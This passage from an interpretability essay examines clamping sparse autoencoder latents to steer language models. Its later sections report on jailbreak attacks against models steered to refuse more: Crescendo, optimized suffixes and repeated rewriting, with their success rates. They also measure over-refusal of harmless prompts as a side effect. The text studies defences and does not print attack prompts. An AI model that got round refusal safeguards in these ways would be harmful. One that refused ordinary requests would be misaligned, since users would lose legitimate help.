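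Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of another and found that many latents combine simpler ones. An earlier study used this method to split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Clamping such a latent changes all its parts together. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task if SAEs are to remain useful. They used two methods to compare dictionaries with each other, but didn't test clamping.

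Matryoshka SAEs try to keep broad and narrow latents in one dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and train several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few hundred latents, for example, have to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

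In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the general latent. If absorption stops that latent from firing on "short", the dictionary's squared error is 2, compared with 1 if the latent fires. This increase in error outweighs the 0.59 reduction in summed activation from absorption unless the sparsity penalty is strong.

In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she" and names such as "Lily". As expected, the corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. On their artificial data, a Matryoshka SAE kept the general latents active and recovered the true directions almost exactly. It took somewhat longer to train and had a slightly larger reconstruction error.

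Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B, and the Matryoshka design did best on five of the eight tests: absorption, classification with few latents, RAVEL and the two group ablations. RAVEL intervenes on latents and measures the model's answers, so the benefit isn't limited to absorption scores. But RAVEL copies values for a set of latents selected by training, which is a more flexible edit than clamping one latent chosen by its label. The Matryoshka design did not do best on the unlearning test, which does clamp latents to a fixed value.

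The smallest dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so they gave each nested dictionary an adjustable weight in the loss. In artificial data with one general and three specific concepts, giving the inner dictionary a weight of 0.25 almost cancelled both distortions.

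On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested dictionary a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on Targeted Probe Perturbation and on several measures of classification and splitting, and it still scored well on absorption. Scores on Spurious Correlation Removal were better at higher fractions. Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal are both ablation tests and are supposed to measure the same thing, and the researchers don't fully understand why the results differ. They expect hedging to make latents worse for steering, but they didn't test this by steering the model in these experiments.

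In 2026, theoretical work has considered the opposite of the "short" case, where one shared latent replaces several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption. Suppose $k$ related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, are present together. Each consists of a shared direction and a distinct part of length $\alpha$, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. Using a latent for each concept costs $\lambda k$. If one shared latent can represent everything except the distinct parts, it costs $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

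$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With three concepts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. If only one concept is present, the shared latent is never more efficient, because it saves no activations. Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data, and it predicted the transition to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings. The formula predicts which representation is more efficient, and so which kind of clamp the dictionary will allow, but not how a language model responds to that clamp. Where the shared latent is more efficient, a clamp can raise or lower fruit in general but not apples alone, because the dictionary has no latent for only apples.

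### Clamping several latents together

If a concept is spread over several latents, a researcher can clamp all of them, which is why Karvonen and colleagues ablate latents in groups. They point out that steering a few important latents can change behaviour, but removing a concept completely requires ablating every latent that represents it. Their main results use groups of 20, few enough for a person to inspect.

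For split concepts, a group also makes amplification more precise. Let $g$ be a broad concept such as San Francisco, and let $n$ narrow latents have the decoder directions $g + u_i$, where the $u_i$ are distinct details. Assume that $g$ and all the details are perpendicular and have length one. Adding one of these decoder directions adds as much of its detail as of San Francisco. Adding $1/n$ of each gives

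$$g + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

The details now have a combined length of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.30 for eleven latents. On a text that is already about San Francisco, a group clamp alters the details more than this addition does. If one narrow latent is at 1 and the others are at zero, setting all eleven to $1/11$ leaves the amount of $g$ unchanged but reduces the original detail to 0.09 and adds ten others.

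For absorbed concepts, a group solves only half the problem. Setting both the general and the merged latent to zero removes the letter from "sand" and "short" alike, but it also removes the word "short". The dictionary has no way to represent that word without its first letter, because

$$t = \sqrt{2}\; d_2 - d_1$$

and an SAE's encoder never gives a latent a negative activation. A researcher would have to clamp the general latent to −1 on this word and keep the merged latent at 1.41.

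Finding the group is difficult too. A search for the latents that best classify S-words will find the main latent and any large splits, but probably not an absorbing latent that covers a single word, since it barely improves the classifier. Searching for decoder directions that resemble the probe would find more absorbing latents, but it would also bring in everything else they represent, and a common letter may have many of them.

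The probe offers a way to avoid these side effects. For each latent in the group, a researcher can remove only the part of its contribution that lies along the probe's direction $p$, which shifts the activation by

$$-\sum_{j} f_j(x)\,(d_j \cdot p)\; p$$

On "short", with $p = s$, this subtracts $1.41 \times 0.71 = 1$ of the letter and leaves the word intact. Chanin and colleagues made the complementary edit, ablating everything in the "short" latent except its letter component, and found almost no effect on spelling. But if the group includes every latent, the sum is the probe's output on the reconstruction (apart from the decoder's constant vector), and it no longer matters how the SAE divided the activation into latents. The researcher could then apply the probe directly to the activation, which would also include any part of the letter in the error term.

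## Whether clamping one latent changes one concept

Clamping one latent may change several concepts. An intervention is fat-handed if it changes causes of the outcome other than its target, and whether a clamp is fat-handed depends on the variables used to describe it.

### One edit, two descriptions

If the variables are the latents and the error term, clamping one latent with the error frozen is exact, because it sets that latent and holds every other variable at its old value. Causal theorists call this a hard intervention, which replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a constant. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes setting a single neuron to zero in the same way.

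Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, identify two properties of hard interventions. Setting two different variables gives the same result in either order, and setting one variable twice gives the same result as the second setting alone. Clamps have both properties if the researcher applies them all directly to the decoder's input. They can lose both if the researcher re-encodes the activation between clamps. In the three-dimensional example, clamping latent 1 to 5 and then latent 2 to 1.4 gave $(5.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$, but the opposite order gave $(5.75,\ 1,\ 0.5)$. Clamping latent 2 to 5 twice moved the activation further than clamping it once. The two properties are therefore guaranteed only for the decoder's input, which the language model never receives.

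Even if a dictionary has both properties, its latents may not match their labels. In the "short" example, the word's latent absorbed the letter S, but the dictionary still has both properties, even with re-encoding, as long as the clamp values are not negative. The next table describes three edits to "short" in terms of concepts and that dictionary's latents.

| Edit to "short" | Change in letter, word | Change in general latent, merged latent (re-encoded) |
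|---|---|---|
| Set the merged latent to 0 | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |
| Remove only the word | 0, −1 | +1, −1.41 |
| Remove only the letter | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ablating the one latent changes both concepts, the word and the letter. Removing only the word concept changes both latents, so someone who treated the latents as the basic variables would call that edit fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than one variable at once. Removing only the letter concept changes neither latent, because the whole change goes into the error term.

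Both descriptions are correct, but a researcher who claims that a concept influences the output is treating concepts as the variables, and so has to judge the clamp by its effect on concepts.

### Two ways to change cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), give a medical example of the same difficulty. Researchers find that high total cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend lowering total cholesterol. They don't know that it has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the example, total cholesterol is medium when one component is high and the other is low, but the probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is.

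Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect. The rate in the whole population is 0.48, so the treatment could lower or raise the risk. Among people whose cholesterol is already medium, the rate is 0.61, which neither way of setting it would produce. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They suggest reporting the whole range of effects, weighting the possible effects by how likely each is, or answering "can't tell". A randomized trial would give one number, for the drug it used, and its results would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

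A concept such as San Francisco can split into several narrow latents. Suppose clamping one latent adds the city together with its bridges, and clamping another adds it together with its software companies. Strengthening the concept by one unit then has different effects depending on which latent the researcher uses, just as the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on whether HDL or LDL rises. Two laboratories with different dictionaries could therefore get different results from clamping "the San Francisco latent", even if each replicates its own results perfectly.

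The analogy fails in three places. First, total cholesterol is by definition made up of HDL and LDL, but a general latent is not the total of the narrow latents split from it. After absorption, it is closer to what those latents don't cover, so clamping it does not change them. Second, the clamp itself is unambiguous because the input, the SAE and the clamp value determine exactly one edited activation. The ambiguity appears only when the researcher redescribes the edit as "raising San Francisco". Third, a doctor can resolve the ambiguity by measuring HDL and LDL, which exist whether or not anyone measures them. The split latents depend on the dictionary size and, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes, on the SAE's training data, so there may be no complete list of components to measure.

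### From the clamp to the causal claim

A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), puts the usual inference without conditions: if the prediction shifts after an edit, the edited activation is causally responsible. For the activation as a vector this is fair, because the edit was the only difference between the two runs. A conclusion about a concept $C$ needs the three conditions for a valid test given at the start (premises 1 to 3 here) and a fourth:

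1. Clamping latent $i$ to $c$ changed the behaviour.
2. The clamp changed how much of $C$ the activation contains, in the intended direction.
3. The clamp changed nothing else that affects the behaviour, except through $C$.
4. The later layers responded through a mechanism that they also use on ordinary inputs.
5. Therefore $C$ influences the behaviour on inputs like these.

The experiment establishes only premise 1. Freezing the error guarantees something like premise 3 for latents, but not for concepts.

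Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a case where premise 3 is doubtful. They studied a latent in Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "references to coffee". It was also active on "coffin", and when they steered it negatively on a sentence about a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with words like "casket". They adopt philosopher Timo Freiesleben's definition, under which a part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Neither condition excludes effects on other concepts, so a latent could meet both for coffee even if steering it also suppresses the word "coffin".

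Premise 4 is the hardest to check. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions push activations away from the values the model normally produces. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, so that the expected behaviour appears through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeeded for the right reason. Clamps at ten times a latent's maximum activation are obvious candidates for this problem.

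Even if all the premises hold, raising a latent on a text without the concept shows only that adding the concept can produce the behaviour. To explain why the unedited model behaves as it does, the researcher has to ablate the concept while the model processes a text that contains it. An unchanged output is then evidence that the concept doesn't cause the behaviour only if the ablation removed all of the concept, and absorption and the error term can each leave some of it in place.

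*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a chatbot can adopt, steers in both directions instead of ablating, because adding a direction can reveal its effect even if other latents carry the same content. This avoids the problem of incomplete removal, but it makes premise 4 less secure because, as the study acknowledges, steering takes the activation off its normal distribution.

### When the side changes don't matter

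Premise 3 allows a clamp to change other concepts if they don't affect the outcome. A second example from Spirtes and Scheines supports this. It changes the probabilities so that medium cholesterol gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease whichever component is high. The manipulation still has two versions, but its effect on heart disease is determinate. Its effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone, is indeterminate, because the probability is 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low. So a clamp may be good evidence about one behaviour and poor evidence about another.

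Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment meets this standard. Ablating everything in the "short" latent except its letter component hardly affected spelling, so the full ablation's effect on spelling can be attributed to the letter. The full ablation would be poor evidence about whether the letter affects how Gemma continues a sentence, because losing the word "short" could easily change the continuation.

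This reply doesn't help if part of the concept is in the error term. The clamp misses that part, and would still miss it even if its side changes were harmless.

### Causal abstraction

A more ambitious reply is that a clean edit was never required. Geiger and colleagues compare a network $\mathcal{L}$ with a simpler causal model $\mathcal{H}$ whose variables people can understand. One map, $\tau$, translates states of the network into states of the simple model, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions. The simple model is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

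$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)})$$

Here $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the state that results from running a model. Editing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and applying it to the simple model $\mathcal{H}$. An edit can change any number of things that $\mathcal{H}$ leaves out, as long as the predictions still hold. For approximate abstractions, the researcher chooses a measure of disagreement and a distribution of interventions over which to summarize it.

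Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ has one variable for "starts with S", which determines the letter the network names, and $\omega$ translates ablating the general latent as removing the S. $\mathcal{H}$ then predicts that the network will stop naming S after the ablation, which is right for "sand" but wrong for "short", an absorbed word. On a test of 95 ordinary S-words and 5 absorbed ones, $\mathcal{H}$ would be 95 per cent accurate and fail only on the absorbed words. On a test of only absorbed words, it would always be wrong. The approximate score is therefore informative only for words like those in the test.

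One could make $\mathcal{H}$ exact by redefining its variable as "starts with S and has no latent that absorbs the S". It would then predict all of these ablations correctly, but it would no longer be about the concept the researcher wanted to test. Geiger and colleagues discuss a related problem with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird pecks at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked a target because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked a scarlet one too. The redefined variable is similarly misleading because it suggests that the first letter matters for "sand" but not for "short", when Gemma uses it for both.

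Abstraction works better when some of the concept is in the error term. In the three-dimensional example, a later layer still read 0.5 of the concept after the ablation. If the layer produces the behaviour only above 1, treating the ablation as complete removal gives the right prediction. If the threshold is 0.4, the behaviour continues, so the prediction is wrong and the test shows this. The remainder counts against the abstraction only where it affects the output. That seems the right standard, but the researcher has to test inputs where the remainder is large.

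Geiger and colleagues don't offer this as a general defence of clamping. They note that an SAE is only an approximate transformation of the network, since its reconstruction loss is never zero in practice. They also rely mainly on interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would take on another input. They argue that if $\omega$ covers only steering, researchers may learn how to control a network's reasoning but will not uncover how the network reasons. Clamping a latent to a value it never reaches on real text counts as steering in this sense.

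### Control without a clean cause

A developer may only need to control a model's output. Ronge and colleagues argue that for safety, reliable control matters more than a detailed interpretation of the model's internals. They compare this with drug approval, where regulators require evidence of a drug's benefits and side effects across varied patients, but not a complete account of how it works.

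This is a good argument for testing a particular clamp before deploying it. But tests of latent 30028 at one strength are evidence about that edit, not about suppressing coffee in general, just as a trial of one cholesterol drug isn't evidence about every way of lowering cholesterol. The tests can also miss side effects. If all the prompts were about drinks, the clamp could pass even if it also made the model avoid mentioning coffins.

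Absorption makes a clamp's failures harder to detect because they are concentrated on particular words, so a sample of prompts can miss them all. A clamp may still work when part of the concept is in the error term, but its effect may vary with how much of the concept each input leaves there. Knowing where the concept is represented therefore helps in choosing which prompts to test.

### Measurements that would support the inference

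Testing premise 2 requires measuring the concept before and after the clamp with a probe trained on labelled examples. Re-encoding with the SAE isn't enough, because the "short" dictionary gives the same latents whether or not the letter is there. A probe may be unreliable on activations unlike its training data. Geiger and colleagues note that successful probing doesn't guarantee that the model uses the information. A probe can therefore show that the clamp changed the concept's representation, but finding out whether the change mattered requires checking the model's output.

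For premise 3, the researcher can run probes for related concepts on the same activations. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) does something similar on artificial data with known features, ablating a latent and comparing the intended drop with the average movement of every other feature. But an average can hide a serious side effect. If one of 1,000 other features moves as far as the target and the rest stay still, the average movement is a thousandth of the target's. Reporting the largest changes, and any in concepts likely to affect the outcome, is safer. Duan measures how far steering spreads to other latents, which helps find side effects but depends on how the SAE divides up concepts.

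A matched control can then separate the target concept from the rest of the edit. Let $p$ be a probe direction of length one for $C$, and split the decoder direction into

$$d_i = (d_i \cdot p)\, p + r$$

The researcher runs the model with the full shift, with only the part along $p$, and with only the part along $r$. If $C$ is responsible, the part along $p$ should reproduce most of the effect and the part along $r$ should have little effect. If both parts have large effects, the clamp works partly through something else. If neither part has a large effect alone, the effect depends on the combination, and the researcher can't attribute it to $C$ from this experiment. The part along $r$ is a stricter control than a random vector of the same length because it keeps the side changes that the clamp made. For a null result, the researcher also has to remove any part of the concept that a probe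 finds in the error term.

None of this tests for ambiguity, because such a test requires changing the concept by another route. The researcher could raise $C$ by the same amount through a different latent, from the same dictionary or another, and compare the outputs. If the results agree, the effect is determinate, at least across the routes tried. The cholesterol trial could not establish this because it used only one drug.

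Premise 4 is more plausible if the effect also appears at clamp values that occur on real text, preferably values copied from another input, because an effect that appears only at extreme values is weak evidence about the model's ordinary processing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) treats an intervention's effect as local and specific to that intervention, and uses larger steering steps to find where its estimates stop holding.

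The researcher should also repeat the clamp in different contexts, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does to see whether a latent's effects are comparable. One might expect a latent for Paris to have similar effects in a question about the capital of France and in a comparison of tourist destinations. If the effects differ, the clamp may still have a real influence in each context, but one label does not explain all of its effects. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* makes the related point that designing steering vectors to disturb other latents as little as possible does not solve the problem of a latent whose interpretation changes with the context.

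## Steering experiments on open models

Most controlled steering experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download and edit. They measure whether an edit brings out the intended concept in the model's answers, and what else it changes. If the result is poor, the latent may have the wrong label, or the edit may be so strong that any direction would have done damage. Absorption and the error term are less likely causes when the aim is to bring a concept out. Raising a latent adds its decoder direction whatever the error term contains, and absorption damages a general latent's encoder, not its decoder direction. (An absorbing latent is different, because raising it brings the absorbed concept along.)

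### AxBench

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare SAEs with other ways of putting a concept into a model's answers. They steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two layers each, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. Language models had written these labels from texts that activate the latents, so each concept had a matching latent.

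For each concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero. Scores on five of the instructions determined the best strength for each concept, and scores on the other five measured how well steering worked at that strength.

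The table gives the average scores. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept. DiffMean takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the resulting vector to the activation. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also adds one vector, but trains it to detect and produce the concept.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
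|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE, adding | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE, clamping only upwards | 0.090 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| SAE, clamping | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.063 | 0.061 |

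The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer with 1 on all three scales. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83 per cent of the answers under additive SAE steering got a zero on at least one of the scales: concept, instruction or fluency. With clamping, at least 91 per cent did.

Additive steering probably scored low because of the direction it adds or the label describing what that direction should do. The error term can't explain the score, because additive steering leaves that term in place. A badly chosen strength is also an unlikely explanation, since Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept, although they used only five instructions to do so. Adding only one direction isn't the problem either, because ReFT-r1 does the same and scored more than three times as high.

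Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the latents' labels by selecting latents without them. For each concept, they used labelled example texts to find the latent that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent can therefore detect a concept well and still be poor at producing it. Wu and colleagues still attribute part of the poor result to Neuronpedia's labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

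With every method, answers followed the instruction less well as the steering strength rose, whether the vector came from an SAE or from labelled examples. The concept score rose and then fell in the earlier layers, so an edit that was too strong lost the concept as well, while in the later layers the score mostly kept rising.

### Why clamping did worse than adding

Clamping scored about half as high as adding on average, though the gap varied. Clamping won 49.2 per cent of its comparisons with adding at layer 31 of the larger model and 36.3 per cent at layer 10 of the smaller model, counting ties as half a win.

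Both edits keep the error term, so it can't explain the gap between them. Nor can the clamp's suppression of activations already above the clamp value, because clamping only upwards avoids this and scored no better. Where the latent is inactive, a clamp and an addition of the same size are identical. The gap must therefore come from tokens on which the latent was already active, where a clamp adds less, or from some difference in how the researchers carried out the two edits.

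The published formula for the clamp suggests such a difference, because it gives the latent's activation as the plain inner product of the encoder vector and the model's activation, without the offset and threshold that keep the latent at zero on most tokens. This may be only shorthand. But if the code does the same, the clamp subtracts a number that is rarely zero, and where that number is strongly negative, even a low clamp value produces a large shift. This would help explain what Wu and colleagues call an odd trend, in which low clamp values had much the same effect as high ones. In both cases, the output contained more of the concept and followed the instruction less. Until someone repeats the comparison with the full encoder, AxBench is weak evidence that clamping is generally worse than adding.

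### A reply with new labels

*Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) reports much better results using clamps that keep the error term. On several sets of concepts, SAEs came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but remained below prompting, a more modest result than the full title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The paper calls prompting a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions.

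The study used Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, of which only ten or eleven were active on a typical token. It took its labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. A latent counts as predicting a tag on a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The study then scored each pairing of a latent with a tag by

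$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \kappa\, FP + FN}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1 - \pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1 - \pi)}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of posts where the latent correctly predicts the tag, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. The share of posts with the tag is $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is a constant that the study set to 0.001. When $\kappa = 1$, the score is the ordinary F1 score. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, $\kappa$ is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses.

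This weighting suits amplification. An absorbed latent fails to activate on many examples of its concept but rarely activates when the concept is absent, and its decoder direction may still work for adding the concept. The same latent would be a poor choice for ablation, which the study didn't test.

The study then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score. This score comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* for choosing latents by their effect on the model's output. This left at most 50 pairs for each Stack Exchange site. The study clamped each latent to 20 values between 100 and 575 while the model answered 20 instructions. It used one set of instructions to choose the value and another to measure the result.

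*Steering LLMs?* differs from AxBench in several ways, not all of them important. It says that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents in AxBench, but they describe choosing it for each concept. *Steering LLMs?* used more instructions to choose the strength, which should make the choice more reliable. Random latents tested with their Neuronpedia labels still did about as badly as in AxBench, so better tuning alone doesn't account for the improvement. Less sparse dictionaries gave similar results, and leaving out the output score made only a modest difference.

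The researchers mainly changed which latents they steered and how they labeled them. The selected latents steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain comes from selection. New labels probably account for much of the rest. On the concept score alone, the gap between clamping and prompting mostly closed, but it stayed wide for random latents with Neuronpedia labels.

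AxBench measures how well a typical latent produces the concept in its automatic label, whereas *Steering LLMs?* measures how well a latent works when someone has picked it from a large dictionary to match a common topic. A researcher who needs to steer towards one particular concept may not find a latent that matches it.

The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench and uses its concepts, while the SAE scores use the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too, but the study didn't train it on them. When the researchers tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a different collection of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

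In the study's examples, an answer could score well even when the steered concept was irrelevant to the request. With a latent for alcohol clamped at layer 17, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer scored 1.5 out of 2. With a latent for China clamped at layer 32, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This scored zero because it ignored the instruction. The judge was also sometimes too strict. It gave no credit for the concept when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. The study describes steering as "controlled damage" to the model and suggests that it is more useful for research than for products.

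### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

AxBench checks whether an answer is fluent and follows the instruction, but not whether the model has become worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues measured this when they clamped latents to make Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 of them active per token, on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

To find a latent for refusal, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each latent to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts. Without steering, the model refused 57.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 clamps raised this figure, while the other 39 lowered it, many by only a few points. Most of the latents active during the refusal therefore don't increase refusals when clamped to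 12. AxBench found the same gap between detecting a concept and producing it.

Latent 22373 had the largest effect, making the model refuse 97 per cent of the unsafe prompts, followed by latent 20528. The table compares these latents with two methods that don't use an SAE. The first is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that tells the model to be responsible and refuse harmful requests. The second, attention steering, uses the same system prompt and increases the weight that 64 of the model's attention heads give to it. The refusal columns come from Wild Guard, a test with plain and disguised requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

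| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Latent 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Latent 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
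| Both latents at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |

The clamp also helped against Crescendo, an attack in which another model leads the target towards a harmful request over as many as ten turns. Clamping latent 22373 at 12 cut the average success rate from 55.9 to 32.6 per cent. With the latent at 10, however, attempts to get the model to blame women's choices for historical pay discrimination succeeded slightly more often than without steering.

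Latent 22373 may represent refusing rather than the harmfulness of a request. If so, holding it at a high value should produce refusals on all prompts, and the refusals of safe prompts would not be a side effect. There would also be no reason to expect the latent to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's benchmark answers, so refusals do not explain its lower scores. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than the others, and its accuracy fell in every broad group of subjects, including mathematics. With both latents clamped at 12, its MMLU score was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

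The error term is unlikely to have caused the losses, because the unclamped reconstruction scored 66.5 per cent on MMLU and 85.7 per cent on GSM8K, close to the original model's scores. Absorption would hardly explain losses in so many subjects either, even if it mixed one other concept into the latent's decoder direction.

To test whether the drop in benchmark scores was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues clamped latent 216, which makes the model bring up Western philosophy. This often lowered scores more than clamping the refusal latent did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The clamp also changed refusal rates, although philosophy has no obvious connection with refusal. In the search over 52 latents, it lowered refusals of unsafe prompts from 57.5 to 34 per cent and raised refusals of safe ones from 5.8 to 30 per cent.

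The strength of the clamps is the explanation that best fits these results. The decoder directions in this SAE have length one, so clamping any silent latent to 12 moves the activation by the same distance. Moving it that far in most directions may disturb the later layers. But the clamps differed greatly in how much they changed refusals, so direction clearly matters for the intended effect. The missing control is a benchmark run with a random vector of length 12 added to the activation. If that did as much damage as clamping the latents, the losses would not be evidence of anything specific to refusal or philosophy.

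### How the damage grows with strength

Weaker clamps did much less harm. O'Brien and colleagues set both refusal latents to 4 and tested the model against suffixes optimized to make it comply. The success rate of suffixes optimized on Phi-3 Mini itself fell from 53.8 to 13.0 per cent, while MMLU fell only from 68.8 to 65.8 per cent and GSM8K rose slightly. With the latents at 6, the success rate was 3.3 per cent and MMLU was 61.7 per cent. These suffixes were optimized against the unsteered model, however, so an attacker who optimized against the clamped one might do better.

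A weak clamp gives little protection against some attacks. In another test, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote its request to try to get an answer. It succeeded 91.4 per cent of the time without steering, and 82.0 per cent of the time with latent 22373 clamped to 6. Clamping the latent to 12 lowered the rate to 10.0 per cent, but the benchmark losses at that setting were large.

The losses can also arrive suddenly. O'Brien and colleagues trained a similar SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and clamped latent 28305, with these results:

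| Clamp value | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 5.4% | 66.8% | 83.9% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 8.5% | 63.4% | 76.6% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by two points but lowered the GSM8K score by more than 50 points. The score on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, fell by only six points, so testing only on multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the damage. GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning, so the clamp acts on every token of a long answer, and one early mistake can spoil the rest.

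(The main text gives a much worse figure for over-refusal in this model. It reports that at 2.5 the model refused 60.65 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contains harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. The same number appears in that row as the GSM8K score, and the appendix gives 8.00 per cent, exactly the rate without steering. The higher figure is almost certainly a copying error.)

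### The same costs without an SAE

Attention steering is a useful comparison because it involves no latent, decoder direction or error term. With it, the model refused about as many unsafe Wild Guard prompts as with latent 22373 clamped to 10, and lost about as much accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, but it refused more of the safe prompts. Losses of this size can therefore occur without a faulty dictionary. They may come from any change to the internal computation that pushes a model of this size far enough towards refusal.

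The match is only approximate. Attention steering included a system prompt, which by itself tripled the refusals of safe prompts. The researchers also chose the 64 heads to steer for their effect on responses to toxic prompts. When they instead chose heads that had little effect on a multiple-choice test, both the gain in refusals and the benchmark losses were small. Similar losses at similar refusal rates suggest that refusing and answering well depend on overlapping parts of the computation, but results from two methods on one model are weak evidence for this.

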